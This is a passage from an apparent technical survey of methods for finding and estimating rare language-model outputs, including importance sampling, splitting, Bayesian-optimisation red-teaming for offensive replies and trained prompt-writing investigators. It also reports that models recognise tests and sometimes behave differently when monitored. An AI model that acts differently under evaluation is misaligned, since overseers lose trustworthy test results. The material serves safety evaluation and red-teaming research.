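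Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of those from real use. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. In the traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. These figures could underestimate how often the model suspects a test, because it may not write the suspicion down.

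More recent models may make the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to a Chinese news account of the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Real conversations help here too. When Williams and colleagues replayed real chats, all three of their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Long tasks with tools are harder to imitate. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool responses. A detector given a real run and a simulated one misidentified the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the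 simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. Outside evaluators rarely have such records. They can replay public conversations from datasets such as WildChat, but can't easily check whether a new model treats those as real.

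## Estimating the chance of a rare output without waiting for it

An evaluator can search for the target response on purpose and then correct for having searched, instead of extrapolating from random queries. The correction matters because a search's *hit rate*, the share of its queries that produce the response, depends on how good the search is. A good search might have a hit rate of 30% for a response whose *natural rate*, the share of ordinary users' queries that produce it, is 1 in 17,000.

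Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem formally. Given a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often a random input gives an output with that property, even when such outputs are too rare to measure by sampling. In their experiments the model always picks the top-scoring token, so only the input is random.

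Finding a response doesn't reveal its natural rate, and we can sometimes know the rate without finding the response. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that hashes its input with SHA-256 and outputs the resulting 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the chance of any one of them is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

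### Weighting each hit

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution q that favours hits, and gives each hit a weight of p(x)/q(x). Here p(x) is the natural probability of input x, not the elicitation probability. With n draws, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ hitᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where hitᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If q draws an input 5,000 times too often, each hit on that input counts for one 5,000th of a hit, so the estimate is right on average.

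Suppose angry accusations make up 1 in 10,000 of the questions that users ask about missing files. Testers draw from these accusations half the time and from all other questions the other half. In 100 draws they get 30 false admissions, all in response to angry accusations. Each admission has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 30 × 0.0002/100 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000, which is 5,000 times lower than the raw hit rate of 30%.

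The standard error from these 100 draws is about 15% of the estimate. Direct sampling, which draws questions at their natural frequencies, would need about 714,000 queries to reach the same precision.

### Four methods on small models

Wu and Hilton compared four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and Python code, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. They drew each input token independently, which made p(x) easy to calculate. The target response was a single token. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, and usually chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

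Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens that would appear less than once, on average, in that many samples, because direct sampling can measure more common ones. For a token with a probability of one in a million, direct sampling would give an estimate of zero 94% of the time, and even more often for one in a billion. They therefore used the best constant guess in place of direct sampling.

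Two of the methods use importance sampling, with

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)

where s(x) is a score for the input and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target token's score, and updates q after every batch. It treats positions separately, so it can miss inputs that work only because of a combination of tokens. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and tending to keep changes that raise the score. It can find such combinations.

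The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the chance from the model's behavior on random inputs, without needing a hit. *Quadratic logit decomposition* records the model's internal activations on these inputs. It splits each set of activations into a component along one direction important to the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. If the two are independent, 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial samples. *Gaussian logit difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses it to estimate how often the target token would score highest.

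Wu and Hilton measured error with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high 1.4, and one that is ten times too low 6.7. These are the average losses:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | None |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Token scores |
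| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Activations |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Gradients |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Gradients |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, but it was not very accurate. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

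The three methods that clearly beat the constant guess all need access to the model's internals. Importance sampling over inputs doesn't in principle, because the ratio p(x)/q(x) depends only on how the evaluator draws inputs. Wu and Hilton note that any method that searches for failures can give an estimate this way if the evaluator can calculate the ratio.

### Zero estimates and splitting

The losses in the table make the methods look better than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator wouldn't know those probabilities. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite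 at zero. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that produced the token. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which divides one rare event into several more common ones. For a graded score s, a target τ and intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to τ,

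P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · …

At each level, the method discards the samples below it, copies the rest and alters the copies at random while keeping them above the level. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six levels, the estimated chance is one in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, the standard error would ideally be about 23% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million samples to be as precise.

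Parulekar and Liu alter activations instead of text, so their method needs access to the model's internals, and some of the altered activations may not correspond to any real input. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it mostly overestimated.

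### Rare replies to one prompt

The same weighting works when the prompt is fixed and the reply is random. In this case, x is a reply and p(x) is the probability that the target model writes it, so the evaluator needs the model's token probabilities to calculate the weights.

Angell and colleagues used this approach to estimate the chance of harmful answers. They drew replies from an unsafe version of each target model, which they made by adding a vector to its activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they checked the estimates against only 10,000 direct samples per request, which can't test estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the five in a trillion they estimated in one case for Phi-4. The method also requires the model's weights, though they suggest that future versions might need only token probabilities and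 the ability to write the start of the reply.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the target model to produce the target response more often. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly with single tokens as targets. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Including the computation for training the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling. For a more common target, with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 59 times more.

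Yang and colleagues checked such low probabilities with a calculation that needs only ordinary outputs and token probabilities. For each output, they added up the target token's probability at every step until the token appeared. The average of these sums over outputs equals the chance that the token appears at all. Suppose the probability of "deleted" at the four steps of a short reply is 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.003 and 0.0001. That reply contributes 0.0034 to the average even though the word never appears in it.

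For the rarest GPT-2 targets, this calculation had a standard error of only 0.74%. Like the calculation for exact strings, it requires an interface that reports probabilities for chosen tokens. Checking for a single word is also a crude way to detect many responses, since "deleted" appears in "I have not deleted anything".

### Methods that need only the text

An evaluator without token probabilities can let the target model write all the text and use a graded score to decide which text to keep. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a reply at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They are more likely to keep the new version if it scores higher. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the evaluator needs only the scores and an interface that can continue a partly written reply. Dorman and colleagues repeat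 the process with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then combine the runs to estimate how often each score occurs in ordinary sampling.

Researchers estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, their method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. Generating that many tokens for a single prompt would cost $16,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. The estimates for the rarest text were still changing substantially as the runs grew longer.

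The method may have trouble when the score gives little guidance. Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token targets and got no hits on those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They gave it only 1.38 times the computation of one of their own estimates, so a longer run might have succeeded.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many replies in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping others. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that weighting only complete strings suits language models poorly, because they write one token at a time. A reply's weight is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. A 50-token hit has a weight of 194 if q makes it 10% less likely at every step, and 0.0085 if q makes it 10% more likely at every step.

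In *twisted* sequential Monte Carlo, a learned function guides the choice of which partial replies to copy. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also derives upper and lower bounds on the logarithm of the quantity being estimated. But learning the function for a binary target requires examples of hits, as Yang and colleagues point out, and these are hard to get when hits are rare.

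*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It reduces the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The target model then continues all 100. If the only hits are ten of the promising copies, the hit rate is 10% but the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.4%. The estimate is right on average even if the method copies the wrong replies, but individual estimates then vary widely.

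### High hit rates with poor estimates

A high hit rate does not guarantee a precise estimate. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue a prompt with toxic text, using 14,336 samples per run. The natural rate was about 0.0000124. The version of their method that used only the graded score had a hit rate of 97.3%, but its estimates varied so much between runs that direct sampling would have needed only 38% as many samples for the same precision. The score of a short fragment is a poor guide to how the reply will end. A version that also used the model's activations had a lower hit rate, 76.7%, but was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

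For importance sampling, Yang and colleagues separate the effect of the hit rate from that of uneven weights. With N samples and a hit rate of r, the variance of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate squared, is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly q boosts different kinds of hit. D is zero if q makes every hit more likely by the same factor. A search that keeps returning to the easiest hits can raise r and D together, and the estimate can get worse.

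For example, suppose that in the case of the angry accusations, ordinary questions also produce the false admission once in 1,000 times. The natural rate is then about 0.00106, and almost all of it comes from ordinary questions. The testers draw only about 50 of those, and 95% of the time none of them is a hit, so the estimate stays near 0.00006, about 18 times too low. The other 5% of the time, they usually get one such hit, with a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.02, 19 times too high. The estimates average to the correct rate over many repeats, but no single estimate is close to it.

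The usual check for this problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each hit. It is 30 when the testers have only the 30 equally weighted hits from the family, and falls to about 1 when they add a hit from an ordinary question, which has a far larger weight. The check therefore gives its most reassuring result when the sample lacks the hits with the most weight. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite sample can't rule out hits of a kind it doesn't contain.

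In this example, the testers can say that angry accusations contribute about 0.00006 to the natural rate. But 50 ordinary questions without a hit only show that the rate among ordinary questions is below about 0.06. Lowering that bound to 0.00006 would take about 50,000 ordinary questions without a hit.

If q never draws ordinary questions, more samples don't help. Liu and colleagues tested a similar problem by loosening the definition of toxic text after sampling, then reusing the samples. Two methods that had concentrated on the strict definition, including twisted sequential Monte Carlo, gave estimates about 60% too low. The score-only version of weighted ensemble sampling gave an estimate 14% too high.

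### Why most adaptive searches can't give a rate

A typical adaptive search for failures reports the share of attempts that succeeded, or the number of queries before the first success. These numbers indicate what a determined person could get from the model with a similar method and budget. Converting them into a natural rate requires both p(x) and q(x), and in most searches neither is known. If a second model has rewritten a prompt 20 times in response to the target model's answers, nobody knows how often users would send that exact prompt, and it is hard to calculate how likely the search was to arrive at it.

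Estimates can stay right on average even when q is adapted. Independent token gradient importance sampling changes q after every batch and weights each batch using the q that produced it. Yang and colleagues instead finish training their model, then draw new samples from the final version.

Evaluators with black-box access can do something similar with categories of prompts. They can use an adaptive search to find categories that produce hits, fix each category's share of the new queries, and take the natural frequencies from a log of users' questions. They then only need to weight the results by category, as in the example of the angry accusations. Within each category, the new prompts have to be ones that users really send. If the evaluators reword the accusations until more of them produce hits, the estimate will be too high.

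## Refining around high scores with a model of the score

Many evaluators want examples of a failure rather than its rate. A graded score lets them concentrate their queries near the inputs that have scored highest so far. The simplest method is *hill climbing*. The evaluator starts with one prompt and scores a few variations of it. If the best variation beats the current prompt, the evaluator continues from that variation. Otherwise, the evaluator tries new variations of the current prompt.

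In the missing-file example, the testers might start with a neutral question whose answers score 0.1 on average. They reword it in three ways, get average scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and then reword the version that averaged 0.3.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used hill climbing to improve prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. The tasks were writing financial formulas, labelling terms in financial text and operating everyday apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three new prompts per round for ten rounds, using one of three methods. The simplest method varied the best prompt based on its errors. The second, a *genetic algorithm*, kept two prompts and sometimes combined them. In the most elaborate method, a team of agents ran code to diagnose the errors before rewriting the prompt.

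Accuracy on new questions rose from 67.5% to about 86% for formulas, from 70.7% to about 77% for labels and from 63.7% to about 79% for apps. Each of the three ways of writing new prompts came first on one task by a small margin, which on formulas was one percentage point, or two questions out of 200. Searching at all raised accuracy much more than the choice among the three did.

### Beam search

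Hill climbing follows one prompt and can get stuck if changes to that prompt stop raising the score. *Beam search* keeps several prompts, expands each of them and keeps the best few results for the next round.

Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, tried a small beam search on prompts for GPT-4o. The search made four versions of a starting prompt (longer, shorter, reordered, and with examples added) and kept the best two. It then made four versions of each of those and returned the best prompt seen. On a reasoning task, this raised the score from 0.40 to 0.80 on the development examples that guided the search, and from 0.20 to 0.50 on separate test examples.

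A random walk of five edits reached only 0.60 on the development examples but matched beam search on the test examples. On summarisation, beam search raised the development score from 0.40 to 0.60, but the test score stayed at 0.30. On the other three tasks, the starting prompt already got every test example right.

With only five development examples, a doubled score means four correct answers instead of two. Suppose the edits made no difference and every prompt had a 40% chance of success on each example. A single prompt would then score 0.80 or more 8.7% of the time. Beam search tried 12 new prompts, and if their results were independent, at least one would score that high about two times in three. The real probability is probably lower because all 12 prompts were scored on the same five examples, but luck could still explain much of the gain.

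Taneja blames overfitting to the development examples, and also suspects that the search favoured edits that raised GPT-5's scores for the reasoning and summarisation answers without improving the answers themselves. New test examples reveal the overfitting but not the second problem, because GPT-5 also judged the test answers and such edits would raise the test score too.

### Predicting the scores of untried prompts

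Hill climbing and beam search discard low-scoring candidates. Bayesian optimisation, which did well in the tuning competition described earlier, learns from every score. Each round has five steps:

1. Convert each candidate prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to the scores so far. This statistical model gives every untried candidate a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
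3. Use an *acquisition rule* to choose the next candidate from these predictions.
4. Query the target model with that candidate and score the output.
5. Add the result to the data and repeat.

The Gaussian process assumes that nearby candidates have similar scores. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation it assumes before any testing, and y the scores observed so far. Let k be the list of correlations between an untried candidate and the tested ones, and K the table of correlations among the tested ones. The predicted score m and its standard deviation s are given by

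m = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ)

s² = σ²(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k)

A common acquisition rule is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, f⁺, counting zero whenever it falls short:

EI = (m − f⁺)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f⁺)/s

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. A candidate can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

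Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose the testers in the missing-file example use just one. They have tried a prompt at position 0, with an average score of 0.1, and one at position 3, with an average score of 0.5. They set μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, and take the correlation between two prompts a distance d apart to be exp(−d²/2). They are considering three new prompts:

| Candidate | Position | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
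|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the best prompt | 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.021 |
| Moderate variation | 4 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Unrelated prompt | 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

The near copy has the highest predicted score, but it is unlikely to score much higher than the prompt it copies. The unrelated prompt could score much higher but probably won't. The testers therefore query the moderate variation and refit the model with the result. If the variation scores 0.7, the predicted score for a prompt at position 5 rises from 0.24 to 0.50.

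### Offensive replies from an older chatbot

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Bayesian optimisation finds more failures than brute-force querying. The main target model was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot now many generations old, and the target response was an offensive reply. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a hit.

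The user messages came from pools of 63,000 to 1 million. The language models Bloom and OPT-66B wrote the messages in two of the pools, and the other pools came from collections of dialogues. Each search had 20,000 queries. The Bayesian searches started with 50 random messages and then chose ten at a time.

Lee and colleagues wanted many different offensive replies, whereas ordinary expected improvement would have looked for increasingly offensive ones. They therefore capped the score to beat at the threshold for a hit and penalised messages whose wording overlapped with earlier hits. One version of the search only selected messages from the pool. Another also replaced up to three words in each selected message, using a second Gaussian process to choose the replacements.

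These are the percentages of queries that produced a hit:

| Pool | Messages | Random | Most offensive messages first | Bayesian, selecting | Bayesian, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 39.1 |
| Written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 41.3 |
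| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 65.2 |

On the Bloom pool, that makes about 160 hits for random search, 2,060 for selecting and 7,820 for editing.

The column "most offensive messages first" shows a non-adaptive method that ranks the whole pool by how offensive the messages themselves are, then sends the top 20,000. This simple method beat Bayesian selection on three of the five pools. When Lee and colleagues gave the Gaussian process the same offensiveness scores, Bayesian selection matched or beat the ranking on every pool. An evaluator who can guess which inputs are promising using little compute should do so, with or without an adaptive search.

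Selection can also use up the hits in a pool. At the random hit rate, all 116,000 ConvAI2 messages would contain about 1,280 hits. Bayesian selection found about 860 of them, or two thirds, by querying 17% of the pool. With the same number of queries, even a perfect selector would have had a hit rate of only 6.4%. Editing reached 44% because it could create messages that weren't in the pool. Training the model that writes the prompts is another way to create new messages.

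Much of editing's success came from messages that were themselves offensive. When Lee and colleagues allowed only inoffensive messages on the Bloom pool, the hit rate for editing with offensiveness scores fell from 41.2% to 15.6%. That was still 26 times the 0.6% for random search, and these hits are more worrying because a polite user could trigger them.

The set-up suited Bayesian optimisation because the classifier gave a graded score and the replies had no sampling noise. Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding, so BlenderBot always gave the same reply to the same message. They also ran the search on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each. On one, editing raised the hit rate from 10.7% to 64.2%. On the other, the non-adaptive ranking did slightly better than editing, at 85.4% against 82.8%.

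### Searching for hidden words

*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) compared several adaptive methods on a word game that resembles a search for an exact string. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, outputs guesses at a hidden English word. An embedding model scores each guess by its similarity in meaning to the hidden word, and the search succeeds when a guess matches the word exactly.

Their own method, BOReFT, first trains on 3,072 words with definitions. It learns to steer the guessing model with a code of 64 numbers that changes the model's internal activations. Nearby codes tend to produce words with related meanings, and Bayesian optimisation then searches over the codes. BOReFT needs access to the internals of the guessing model, but it needs only scores from the system it is searching. An evaluator could therefore use it to write prompts for a black-box target model.

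Each method had 500 guesses per run, including the same ten starting words. The 15 runs used five hidden words that were not among the training words, with three sets of starting words for each:

| Method | How it makes guesses | Words found, out of 15 | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOReFT | Bayesian optimisation over codes | 8 | 0.892 |
| BOPRO | Shows the model scored guesses picked with a Gaussian process | 3 | 0.846 |
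| OPRO | Shows the model its scored guesses and asks for a better one | 3 | 0.831 |
| MiGrATe | Retrains the model, partly on high-scoring guesses | 1 | 0.798 |
| AutoDiscovery | Explores a branching tree of guesses | 0 | 0.757 |
| Random sampling | Repeats the same request | 0 | 0.710 |
| SDPO-TTT | Retrains the model on feedback about its latest guess | 0 | 0.709 |

Bayesian optimisation restricted to the 3,072 training words found none of these hidden words, because they weren't on its list. When the hidden word was on the list, this search succeeded in all 15 runs, while BOReFT succeeded in six. A fixed list is therefore the better choice when the evaluator is confident it contains a hit.

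Two of the adaptive methods made no progress during the search. SDPO-TTT's guesses had an average similarity of 0.633 in the first 50 and 0.630 in the last 50, both below the best starting word's 0.683. In every run, at least 29% of its guesses were "cloud". Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method was designed for detailed feedback, such as an error message that explains what went wrong. A similarity score doesn't show how to improve a guess, and the method's prompt doesn't list earlier guesses.

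AutoDiscovery's guesses averaged 0.624 at both the start and the end. It kept trying new words but rarely built on its best ones, and only 0.6% of its guesses beat the best so far. This much exploration suits open-ended scientific discovery, AutoDiscovery's original purpose, better than a search for one word. Agarwal and colleagues tried only one configuration, so other settings might have done better. MiGrATe improved from 0.637 to 0.742, but about two thirds of its guesses were repeats.

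The comparison covers only five words, and its score is smoother and less noisy than most scores of a language model's behaviour. In a second test, on designing molecules, BOReFT had the highest average score for only one of three properties. For another, OPRO averaged 0.965 and BOReFT 0.645.

BOReFT's success also depended on a small search space. Agarwal and colleagues widened the range of each of the 64 numbers by about 23% on average, which multiplied the volume of the space by 471,000. BOReFT then found four words instead of eight. When they widened the ranges further, it found none.

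### When refinement stalls

Refinement needs scores that differ, so with a binary score a Gaussian process can only spread the queries out until the first hit. Greedy decoding can cause a similar problem even with a graded score, because small changes to a code leave the model's word unchanged, and the score stays flat until the word switches. Sampling smooths the average score but adds noise. In the word game, BOReFT found eight words with greedy decoding and four at temperature 0.5, so the noise outweighed the benefit of smoothing there.

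Noise can stop hill climbing. Suppose the testers' current prompt has a true average score of 0.3 but got 0.5 in a lucky test. A variation with a true average of 0.4 will usually score below 0.5, so the search will reject a real improvement. Retesting the current prompt alongside each new set of variations corrects this.

Zhu and colleagues did this when they used their agents to improve the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, which lasted about 48 hours, they compared new prompts with the current one on real users. The measured gains of the winning prompts added up to a 29.4% rise in the share of users who returned the next day. But the winner of each round tends to be partly lucky, like the worst cell in a grid. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimated the rise at 13.2%.

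A search can also stop at a *local optimum*, a candidate that beats all its close variations but isn't the best overall. The testers might find a question that makes the assistant hedge ("I may have removed it"). Every small change to that question could lower the score, even though a full admission requires a completely different question. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found many local optima with similar scores when language models searched for algorithms. The usual remedy is to restart from new random prompts. If one start in five leads to a hit, ten starts give an 89% chance of at least one.

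Restarts help less if small edits change the output completely, because one prompt's score is then a poor predictor of its neighbours' scores. The reworded requests to Phi-4, described earlier, are an example.

Evaluators can use an initial random sample to check for this problem before refining, by measuring how quickly the scores of two prompts become unrelated as the distance between their embeddings grows. If scores are no more similar for close prompts than for distant ones, a model based on those embeddings can't predict scores, and random search will do as well. When Zhu and colleagues measured this, scores stayed related over a distance about four times as large for labelling financial terms as for the other two tasks.

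Edits that worked on one problem may also fail on the next. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined about 20,000 results from prompt searches. Edits that added complexity tended to go with worse results on mathematics, while edits that laid out steps tended to go with better results on logical reasoning. These are correlations, but they are a reason to test edits in each new search instead of reusing whichever worked best in the last one.

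*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) found that many prompts close to the best one perform almost equally well, which makes the best few hard to tell apart. This matters less to an evaluator than to someone tuning a product, because an evaluator who needs a single hit can use any of these prompts.

### When the scorer is wrong

A search that refines around high scores also refines around outputs that the scorer has wrongly scored high. Suppose the assistant gives the false admission in 0.05% of its outputs, and the scorer flags all of these but also 0.5% of the other outputs. In 10,000 random tries, the testers would get about five correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so only 9% of the flagged outputs would contain the admission.

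False hits often have a cause that the search can reproduce. A program that looks for "I deleted the file" also flags "It would be wrong to say I deleted the file", and some questions will repeatedly prompt that denial. Suppose the testers run another 10,000 queries on variations of all 55 flagged prompts, and 20% of the outputs repeat the original prompt's hit, whether real or false. That gives 2,000 flagged outputs, about 182 of them real. The apparent hit rate has risen from 0.55% to 20%, but 91% of the hits are still false. If the false hits are easier to reproduce than the real ones, the share of real hits falls further.

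To check for this overfitting, Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 exchanges per method from the ConvAI2 searches. The classifier had flagged 224 of the exchanges from the editing search, and a majority of the judges agreed with it on 131, or 58%. For two baselines that generated new messages from known hits, a majority agreed with it on 38% and 28% of the flagged exchanges. Lee and colleagues concluded that the search had not badly overfitted to the classifier.

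That comparison favors the editing search, because the share of flags that are correct rises when real hits are more common, even if the classifier is no more reliable. A fairer measure is how often the classifier flagged exchanges that people judged inoffensive, which was 30% for the editing search (93 of 314) and 8% and 14% for the baselines. The editing search did concentrate on exchanges that fooled the classifier, or at least on borderline ones. It was still the best of the three, since it found five to six times as many confirmed hits as either baseline.

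*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for the scorers used in safety tests. The study collected 6,642 human labels of outputs from four open models under five search strategies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four common scorers did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only outputs that another automatic scorer had flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. The scorers' accuracy over all outputs would therefore be higher, but an adaptive search builds on the flagged outputs.

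Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the searches progressed, which suggests that the searches were partly optimising noise in the scores. Random search has this problem too if it makes enough tries. In one comparison, a strategy that tried up to 10,000 random variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

### Checking hits before refining them

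The most reliable remedy is to have a person read the flagged outputs. In the missing-file example, reading 55 outputs at one a minute takes less than an hour. If there are too many to read, the testers can check a random sample and multiply the total number of flags by the share of the sample that is real.

That share has to be measured on the search's own outputs, because a scorer that does well on a typical test set can produce mostly false positives when hits are rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that take audio input, a model judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 outputs. It missed three of the 186 unsafe outputs and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so about 81% of its flags were correct. If only 0.05% of outputs were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 10,000 outputs would produce about five correct flags and 1,370 false ones.

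*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each target response instead of stopping at the first. The number needed depends on the share of flags that are real. If the errors are independent, four flagged outputs are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is real when 58% of flags are real, and 32 are needed when 9% are.

Evaluators can also use one scorer to guide the search and a different one to count the hits. This catches mistakes that only the first scorer makes. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that scorers were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong, and that averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for a hit, which removes some false hits but can lose real ones. They also suggest including human judgements in the search itself.

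Human checks help most if they come before the next round of refinement. If the testers discard the 50 false hits first, they can use the second 10,000 queries for variations of the five real ones. At the same 20% rate, they would find about 2,000 real hits instead of 182.

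## Training a model to write prompts for a given response

The searches described so far start from scratch for each new target response. An evaluator with hundreds of target responses can instead train a second language model to read a target response and write prompts that produce it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained several such models, which they call *investigators*, mostly to write prompts for Llama 3.1 8B.

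Some of their targets are exact strings, and others are *rubrics*, which pair a question about the output with the answer the evaluator wants. For the missing-file example, the question might be whether the assistant takes the blame for the deletion, with "yes" as the wanted answer.

### The objective

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target model responds to prompt x with the string y. If success were all that mattered, the best prompt would be the one with the highest log p(y | x). Li and colleagues add a term for variety and another for fluency, and train the investigator to raise the average of

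log p(y | x) − β₁ log π(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

Here π(x | y) is the probability that the investigator writes x when given y. The second term is larger for prompts that the investigator rarely writes, so it favours using several strategies. To get the string "over the lazy dog", for example, the investigator can either ask the model to repeat the words or write "The quick brown fox jumps". The third term uses p(x), the probability of the prompt as text, which is very low for gibberish.

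If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this probability is the chance that x was the prompt, given the response y. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of sampling.

Suppose the testers want the string "I deleted the file". The prompt "Say: I deleted the file" produces it 90% of the time but has a p(x) of one in 10 million. "Did you delete my file?" is 1,000 times as common but produces it 0.1% of the time. The product of p(x) and the success rate is almost the same for both, so the ideal investigator would write them about equally often.

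Smaller weights change this balance. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The ideal probability of each prompt is then proportional to

[p(y | x) · p(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

and the investigator would write the first prompt about 26,500 times as often as the second. Prompts that ordinary users might send therefore count for little unless they also work very well.

### Training in stages

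Training has three stages:

1. Take prompts from real conversations or web text, have the target model respond to each, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each of a new set of target strings, and calculate p(y | x) for every prompt. Then compare the prompts in pairs and train the investigator to prefer the one with the higher probability.
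3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have been likely to write.

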